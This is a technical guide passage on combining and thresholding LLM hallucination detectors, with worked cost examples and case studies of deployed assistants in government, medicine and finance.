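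Accepting a flag from either check makes most sense when the two checks look for different things. An existence lookup can catch the invented *Journal of Harbour Engineering*, and an entailment model can catch "eighteen years", but neither can replace the other. A cascade that required both to flag would miss "eighteen years", because that claim contains no name to look up.

### When both checks make the same mistakes

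The calculation above is probably too optimistic, because if one checker misjudges a paraphrase, another often will too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this with nine language models from seven families. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels per pair.

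The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always err together. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, for k judges with average correlation φ:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). If the judges' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other datasets, the panel fell 14 and 8 points short of the prediction for independent judges, and the best single judge beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Weighting the votes by accuracy barely helped.

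The same kind of correlation would badly damage the cascade. If two checks have error rates e₁ and e₂, the chance that both are wrong about the same claim is:

e₁ × e₂ + φ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

The two checks wrongly flag 10% and 20% of sound claims, so the chance that both flag the same sound claim rises from 2% to 0.02 + 0.39 × 0.12 = 6.7%.

| Rule | Recall, independent | Recall, correlation 0.39 | Precision, independent | Precision, correlation 0.39 |
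|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either flags | 98% | 93% | 16% | 17% |
| Cascade | 72% | 77% | 65% | 38% |

The cascade catches slightly more errors because the two checks also tend to miss the same ones, but its false alarms more than triple. Even at a correlation of 0.16, the lowest between any two of Kohli's judges, precision would be only about 50%.

Kohli's sample deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so correlations may be lower on clear cases. They may also be lower between detectors that use different evidence. A team can run both checks on its labelled sample and count how many sound claims and how many wrong claims both flag. The relevant false-positive rate for a cascade is the judge's rate on claims that the small checker has already flagged, which is likely to be higher than its rate on claims in general.

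### Cascades that pass on uncertain cases

A cascade can also pass on the claims that a check classifies with low confidence, whether or not it flagged them. A later check can then correct misses as well as false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested such a cascade with three decision models for each type of error. The most accurate model classified every item and passed those with the lowest confidence to the second model, which did the same. The third model classified the remaining items.

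On three of the five error types, this raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points over the best single decision model, and the cascade matched or beat gpt-6-sol at 1% to 3% of its cost. Gains of that size can't close the gap on violations of the user's instructions, where gpt-6-sol led the best decision model by almost eight points.

Liu and colleagues tried 36 combinations of limits on how much each model could pass on to the next. They describe their reported result as optimistic because they chose the best combination using the same items they tested it on. The models' confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones only moderately well, and a mistake made confidently never reaches the next stage.

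The savings depend mostly on how many cases the cheap check settles. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives a general formula, in which each detector's cost counts only for the share of cases that reach it:

cost = k₁ + β₁k₂ + β₁β₂k₃ + …

Here β₁ is the share of cases that the first detector passes on, β₂ is the share of those that the second passes on, and so on. In the paper's cascade, the first detector used token probabilities that come with the answer and passed on 42.6% of cases. The cascade cost about 72% as much as running every detector on every case. The saving is larger in the worked example, where only 13.5% of claims go to a judge that costs over 100 times as much as the small checker.

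### Choosing a detector for each question

Adaptive routing chooses a detector before running any. *HalluScan* tests this with a classifier that predicts the risk of hallucination from features such as the subject, the length of the answer, and whether it contains numbers or citations. Low-risk answers go to an entailment model, medium-risk ones to a repeated-sampling check, and high-risk ones to self-evaluation, in which the model rates its own claims.

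In the study's latest version, the router sends 40% of answers to the entailment model, 25% to repeated sampling and 35% to self-evaluation. By the paper's count, repeated sampling and self-evaluation each take five model passes per answer, and the entailment model takes none. The router therefore averages 0.6 × 5 = 3 passes per answer, compared with 5 for using self-evaluation on everything. Its estimated AUROC is 0.634, compared with 0.688 for self-evaluation alone.

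This is weak evidence for routing. The 0.634 is simply the average of the three detectors' overall scores, weighted by how often the router uses them:

0.40 × 0.584 + 0.25 × 0.638 + 0.35 × 0.688 = 0.634

A router that assigned answers at random in the same proportions would get the same estimate. The paper calls the figure an upper bound that depends on how well the classifier estimates risk, but it doesn't report a measured AUROC for the router.

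It is also uncertain whether routing saves compute. The entailment check itself takes compute because it uses a language model to extract claims. The paper's formula for self-evaluation needs only one rating of each claim. If that takes one pass instead of five, running self-evaluation on everything would use less compute than routing.

In this study, semantic entropy, the LLM judge and the check against retrieved evidence, three of the six detectors, tended to give correct answers slightly higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. The answers came from small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. These models often repeated the same common misconception when they were wrong and varied their wording more when they were right, which raised the entropy of correct answers. The judge and the retrieval check gave nearly the same score to everything.

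The paper reversed all three scores, but none then did much better than guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Over all 600 answers, the reversed scores had AUROCs of 0.527, 0.510 and 0.454. Reversing the retrieval check lowered its AUROC from 0.546 to 0.454. A team should check on labelled answers that each detector's scores rise with the risk of error, and drop any detector whose AUROC is close to 0.5.

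### Learning how much weight to give each score

Instead of combining yes/no verdicts, a team can combine the scores and set one threshold on the result. Bouchard and Chauhan use a weighted average of K confidence scores:

combined score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

The weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Their software tries different weights on answers that people or code have already graded. It can first find the weights that best rank the answers and then choose a threshold, or it can choose both together to maximise F1. Because no weight can be negative, the software can at best give a weight of zero to a detector that tends to rank answers in the wrong order.

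Bouchard and Chauhan tested the weights on answers not used to fit them. For Gemini's answers, the combination's F1 for recognising correct answers was 0.62 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 0.58 for the best single score. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities, the combination scored 0.49 and the best single score 0.53. Most of the individual scores also did better than logistic regression, a standard way to turn several scores into one probability.

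Learned weights can help when the scores contain different information. For example, QAFactEval gained 1.7 points from adding entailment scores. But learned weights can't create independent evidence, and they need new labels whenever a detector changes. A team with only a few hundred labelled answers should compare any learned combination with the best single detector and with a plain average before adopting it.

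### Setting a threshold from the cost of mistakes

Maximising F1 is a poor default for a live system because it ignores what mistakes cost. If a false alarm costs C_false and missing an error costs C_miss more than catching it, the expected cost per claim is:

p × (1 − recall) × C_miss + (1 − p) × false-positive rate × C_false

The best threshold minimizes this cost. The same formula can compare two detectors. On RAGTruth, gpt-6-sol's recall and false-positive rate were both 25.6 points higher than pplx's. If 5% of answers contain a hallucination, there are 19 sound answers for every hallucinated one. Ignoring the price of the models, gpt-6-sol is the better choice only if a miss costs more than 19 times as much as a false alarm. If only 1% of answers contain a hallucination, a miss would have to cost more than 99 times as much.

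When a score is a reliable probability that a claim is wrong, the best rule is to flag every claim that scores above:

C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold should differ by hallucination type because the costs differ. Suppose a false alarm costs $0.50 of someone's time. If a contradiction like "eighteen years" costs $10 when it reaches a user, the threshold is 0.5 ÷ 10.5, or about 5%. If a harmless addition like the Dawes Point claim costs $1, the threshold is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 33%. Setting separate thresholds requires separate scores for contradiction and lack of support, which an entailment model can provide. An existence lookup needs a threshold only for how closely a title must match.

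Few scores are reliable probabilities. In *HalluScan*, the average gap between predicted and actual hallucination rates was 37 percentage points for the entailment model and 39 for self-evaluation. A team should therefore try a range of thresholds on its labelled claims and calculate the cost of each.

Some teams can't estimate the cost of a missed hallucination but know how many false alarms they can handle. They can set a maximum false-positive rate and accept the recall it allows. *The Detectability Gap* sets the limit at 30% and reports recall of 66%, 69% and 88% on three sets of questions. That limit would be far too high for a system with few errors. If 5% of answers were wrong, even 88% recall would mean 44 real errors among 329 flags per 1,000 answers. A single limit can also protect users from some kinds of hallucination better than others. At the same false-positive rate on one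 set, the detector caught 58% of one kind and 92% of another.

### Testing the threshold and setting it again

A threshold chosen on a set of answers will look better on those answers than on new ones. A team should divide its labelled sample in two, choose every threshold and weight on one part, and use the other part only once, for the final test. Claims from the same answer should stay in the same part, as should answers based on the same source, because their errors are often related. In a cascade, the team must choose the thresholds of both checks together, since changing the small checker's threshold changes which claims reach the judge.

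The test set needs enough errors of each type. If it has only 20 contradictions and the system detects 16, the measured recall is 80%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 58% to 92%.

Thresholds often don't transfer between kinds of question. *HalluScan* chose thresholds on one of three sets of questions and applied them to the others. The average F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.85, depending mainly on how common hallucinations were. They appeared in 2.5% of answers to school science questions, 74% of answers to Google search questions and 93% of answers to questions about misconceptions. The best thresholds averaged 0.82 on the search questions and 0.85 on the misconceptions, below the 0.85 and 0.96 that flagging every answer would have given.

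A team should set its thresholds again when the answering model, its prompt, a detector or the kind of document changes. It should also do this when the consequences of a mistake change or errors become noticeably more or less common. Reviewing flagged answers will reveal a rise in false alarms but not a rise in misses, so people also need to check a small random sample of the answers that passed.

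## Choosing a combination for four kinds of system

A team that has a labelled sample and a list of detectors still has to decide which ones to run, in what order, and what to do with the answers they flag. Six questions settle most of this. The earlier ones rule methods out, so it saves work to answer them in order:

1. What evidence exists when the system produces an answer? A source allows a faithfulness check, and a log of tool calls allows a check on reported actions. With neither, the team has to search for evidence or rely on signs of uncertainty.
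2. Which types of hallucination matter? A system that must not add anything needs a check that flags unsupported claims as well as contradictions.
3. What do a miss and a false alarm cost? This sets the thresholds and decides whether one flag is enough to hold an answer back.
4. How long can the user wait?
5. What access does the team have to the model?
6. Who handles the flags, and how many can they handle in a day?

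You can't answer the second question from a metric's name. DeepEval, a toolkit for testing systems built on language models, has a "faithfulness" metric that accepts any claim that doesn't contradict the source. It should give the bridge answer four out of five, although the source supports only one of the five claims.

Waiting time can also rule out a design. GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers from UK government guidance, took 10.7 seconds per answer on average, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Users liked seeing the start of an answer before the rest was written, but offering this would require redesigning some of the safety checks. Any check that needs the whole answer is hard to combine with showing the start early.

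A team that runs its own model has the access needed to add a probe. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested probes on financial questions and found them most useful for confident answers, where token probabilities are not very informative.

Reviewers miss errors too. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026), a human reviewer caught every invented identity but missed about half of the dropped qualifiers and plausible new claims. The share of outputs containing a fabrication fell only from 96.7% to 75.0%.

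### Four selections

| | News summariser | Support assistant with RAG | General chatbot without a source | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely types | Unsupported details, wrong names and figures | Unsupported claims, some contradictions | False facts, fabrications | Invented references, claims that the cited paper doesn't support, false reports of actions |
| First check | Entailment model on each sentence | Small entailment or span checker on every answer | Token probabilities, or repeated sampling if the provider hides them | Tool log and existence lookup |
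| Second check | LLM judge on every summary | LLM judge on flagged answers | Web search for doubtful or high-stakes claims | Entailment model or judge on each cited claim |
| What to look up | Quotations, in the article | Links, product names, order details | References, packages, court cases | Every reference and reported action |
| What goes to a person | Summaries that either check flags | Answers that both checks flag | User complaints and a random sample | Partial matches, and conflicts between log and report |
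| Still uncovered | Errors in the article, misleading emphasis | Outdated documents, missing conditions | Errors that the model repeats confidently | Flawed papers, and relevant ones it never found |

**News summariser.** Nobody is waiting for the summary, and the volume is small. At the $0.0075 per whole-answer judgement calculated earlier, judging 200 summaries a day costs $1.50. The entailment model is used to catch what the judge misses rather than to save money, so a flag from either should send the summary to an editor. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris) found that LLM judges usually agree with people better than other metrics do in summarisation, question answering and translation.

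**Support assistant.** A small checker alone would probably raise too many false alarms, because support answers contain a lot of text that isn't a factual claim. *HalluDetect* (2025), a study of a legal chatbot, reports that LettuceDetect caught 97% of hallucinations with 31% precision. LettuceDetect flagged suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks such as "the doctor should have given the correct medicines". A multi-stage check with GPT-4o-mini that filtered out such remarks caught 94% with 54% precision.

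**General chatbot.** The system should first pick out the factual questions, because asking the model five more times is wasteful for greetings or poems. An LLM judge working from memory is a weak second check. Ren and colleagues concluded that the models they tested missed too many hallucinations to be used in medicine or law. For such subjects, it is often best to have the chatbot search for a source before it answers.

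**Research agent.** The log, the lookup and the faithfulness check find different errors, so a flag from any one of them should be enough to treat the output as a possible error. Checking references while the agent works can also catch a nonexistent paper before the agent builds an argument on it. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a system that checks the user's request, the plan, the research and the final report, and calls in a person when its confidence is low.

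If people can review only a few runs, they can use a small classifier to choose which ones. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), one such classifier found four to eight times as many false reports of success as LLM judges did for the same amount of human review. Neither was precise enough to use without human review.

### The support assistant with assumed numbers

Every figure in this list is an assumption, to be replaced with a team's own measurements:

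- The assistant writes 10,000 answers a day. Of these, 100 contain a contradiction and another 400 contain an unsupported claim.
- The small checker flags 80% of the answers with contradictions, 90% of those with unsupported claims and 20% of the sound ones. It costs $0.70 a day.
- The LLM judge costs $0.0075 per answer. If it sees every answer, it flags 90%, 80% and 10% of the three groups.
- Among answers that the small checker has already flagged, the judge flags 95%, 85% and 30%. These rates are higher because the two checks tend to agree.
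- The system holds flagged answers until a support agent has checked them, which takes one minute and costs $0.50.
- The budget for checking is $550 a day.

| Per day | Small checker, then judge | Judge on every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions caught, of 100 | 76 | 90 |
| Unsupported claims caught, of 400 | 306 | 320 |
| False alarms | 570 | 950 |
| Answers held for an agent | 952 | 1,360 |
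| Agents' time | 16 hours | 23 hours |
| Model cost | $18 | $75 |
| Total cost | $494 | $755 |

Only the cascade fits the budget, and nearly all of its cost is agents' time. It also spares most customers the wait for the judge, which checks only 23% of the answers.

Judging every answer would catch 28 more errors for an extra $261, or about $9 each. If a typical missed error costs the company more than that, the team has a good case for a larger budget. The case weakens as errors get rarer. If only 1% of answers contained a hallucination, in the same proportions, each extra error caught would cost about $46.

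### A medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a two-stage check in unusual detail. MAM-AI is an Android app that answers clinical questions offline from 87 guideline documents. For each question, it retrieves three passages and passes them to a small language model. Ren used the check to help choose that model before release, and neither of the check's two judges runs in the app.

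Ren gave three models the same 2,989 questions, each with up to three passages already rated highly relevant, and repeated the test with three prompts. Because every question came with good passages, any unfaithful answer was caused by the model and not by the search system.

The first candidate for judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model. On an earlier task, grading answers against criteria written by physicians, its pass rate was the closest to the physicians' among five models. But it failed the tests that Ren had set in advance for detecting hallucinations, because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. Leaving out a dose may make an answer unhelpful, but it isn't a fabrication. A judge that does well on one grading task therefore needs to be tested again before it is used for a different one.

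Ren replaced it with two models. Lynx-70B, the larger of the Lynx judges described earlier, passed or failed every answer. GPT-5 then classified each failed answer as a contradiction, an unsupported addition, an omission, a refusal or unclear. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations. The table shows the results with the app's prompt.

| Model | Contradictions | Unsupported additions | Omissions | Refusals | Hallucination rate |
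|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B (chosen) | 44 | 55 | 26 | 7 | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 88 | 105 | 30 | 103 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21 | 90 | 8 | 0 | 3.7% |

The second stage mattered most for Gemma 3n, where 133 of the 326 failures in the table were only omissions or refusals. Ren reports that Lynx's precision was 36% to 57%, but the published counts imply 47% to 93% across the nine combinations of model and prompt. The counts leave out "unclear" answers, but these would explain the gap only if there were many of them, and Ren calls that group small.

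Sorting by type also revealed a side effect of the app's prompt. Ren had rewritten the prompt because the app too often told nurses to see a doctor. With Gemma 4, the new prompt cut refusals among Lynx's failures from 27 to 7, and contradictions fell from 51 to 44, but unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55.

The evidence is weakest for the answers that Lynx passed. GPT-5 checked 50 of these for each combination, and Ren used the results to estimate the full hallucination rate. For the chosen model and prompt, the estimate was 23.1%, which would mean the two-stage check had found only one in seven unfaithful answers. For Qwen with another prompt, the estimate was 96.0%, while the two-stage check gave a rate of 0.97%.

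Ren considers these estimates unreliable because GPT-5 counted sound medical details as unsupported whenever the three passages didn't contain them. This objection is fair for this app, whose prompt allows it to use general medical knowledge when the passages are irrelevant. But for a system that must stay within its sources, those details are extrinsic hallucinations, and Lynx would have missed most of them. The 3.3% is therefore best treated as a minimum.

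Another 16 of the failures came from conflicting guidelines. One recommends repeating a dose of emergency contraception if a woman vomits within three hours, while another gives a limit of two hours for the same pills. An answer that follows one contradicts the other, so the team needs a rule for which one takes priority.

A planned field test didn't take place, and no clinicians have reviewed the app's answers. The results are good evidence for choosing Gemma 4 over Gemma 3n, but they don't show that the app is safe to use with patients.

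### Deployed assistants in government and finance

The UK's Government Digital Service made GOV.UK Chat available in its app in March 2026. By the official launch in May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The team combines automated tests, expert review of conversations, and live monitoring that flags possible problems for people to review (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026).

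A second language model screens each answer before the user sees it. According to the Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, an official record from October 2025, this filter looks for advice, unsuitable language or tone, and poor quality. The record mentions agreement with the source only among the tests the team ran during development. Users get links to the pages behind each answer and a reminder to check them.

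In two pilots with 26,000 questions, measured accuracy rose from 76% early on to 90%. Many of the remaining failures answered only part of the question, which no hallucination detector would flag.

The project's code also shows how a faithfulness score can mislead. *Add faithfulness metric* (chaecramb, 2025) added a version of DeepEval's metric to the automated tests. The metric splits the answer into claims and gives each a verdict of "yes", "no" or "idk" (I don't know), and only "no" lowers the score. In the example run, the metric received no source text, every verdict was "idk", and the answer got a perfect score of 1.0.

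A colleague later traced this to a bug in the test, which looked for the answer's sources in a database where nobody had saved them. A team can catch this kind of bug by running its metric once with an empty source and once with an invented claim, and checking that both scores drop.

The best data on hallucination types come from a financial chatbot in Korea. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that human assessors flagged 960 of the chatbot's 2,265 answers for errors of any kind. Experts inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 hallucinations, which suggests that about 22% of all answers contained one.

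| Type | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported detail or opinion | 82 | 37% |
| Answer to a question that the passages couldn't answer | 65 | 29% |
| Contradiction of the passages or the earlier conversation | 45 | 20% |
| Irrelevant answer | 21 | 9% |
| Refusal although the passages had the answer | 11 | 5% |

The first two rows, about two thirds of the cases, are extrinsic hallucinations by this report's definitions because the claims lacked support. A metric that flags only contradictions would have missed them all. A detector that looks only for unsupported claims would miss the cases in the last two rows, which aren't hallucinations under those definitions but still fail the customer.

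### What to watch after launch

The overall flag rate can stay level while one type of flag rises and another falls, so a team should track contradictions, unsupported claims and failed lookups separately. A jump in contradictions may mean that the assistant and the checker are using different versions of a document. A jump in unsupported claims is often a sign that the search system no longer finds the right passages.

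In the worked example, the cascade holds 9.5% of answers, and chance alone would move that share by up to about 0.6 percentage points on most days. Larger changes are worth investigating, although a new mix of questions can also cause them. Agents' decisions show whether the extra flags are real errors or false alarms.

**A random sample of unflagged answers.** In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the detector failed to flag 203 answers that people had labelled as hallucinated, so the system never tried to repair them.

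In the worked example, the cascade leaves $56 of the daily budget, enough to check 50 unflagged answers a day at two minutes each, or 1,500 a month. If 20 of those contained a hallucination, the rate would be 1.3%, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 2.1%. The assistant sends about 9,050 unflagged answers a day, so the cascade would miss roughly 80 to 190 errors a day. It catches 382, so its recall would be between 67% and 83%. Reviewers have to apply the same rule on true additions as the detector does, or they will repeat the problem in Ren's estimates.

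**Changes of model, prompt or documents.** A new model can change the mix of errors as well as the number. When Cho and colleagues gave two models the same 404 questions and passages, GPT-5-mini and a keyword search classified the failures:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Refused although the passages had the answer | 186 | 3 |
| Answered although the passages didn't have the answer | 14 | 44 |
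| Contradicted, added to or strayed from the passages | 14 | 21 |

A team that switched from GPT-4o to Gemini would see far fewer failures overall but more hallucinations, so it should rerun its labelled sample before switching models. Testing each part of the system separately, as GOV.UK Chat's test software *govuk-chat-evaluation* does, helps to locate a new fault. GOV.UK Chat's source documents change every day, so a stored answer that was right last month may now be wrong. Saving the version of each source with the answer lets a team find and recheck the affected answers.

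Reviewed flags and user complaints make good test cases. *RAGAL* (2026), a report on a technical support assistant at a government agency, describes how replaying two real incidents exposed three defects that no synthetic test had caught. The defects included text that the system had silently cut off and a ranking rule that put eight passages from manuals above the support ticket containing the answer.

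Reviewing flagged answers can also improve the detector. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025), people check each answer that the detector flags, and the false alarms become difficult training examples of sound answers. Strong language models check the answers that the detector passes, but the researchers discard an answer if the models disagree with the detector. Some of the discarded answers are probably hallucinations that the detector missed, so it would be better to have a person check them.
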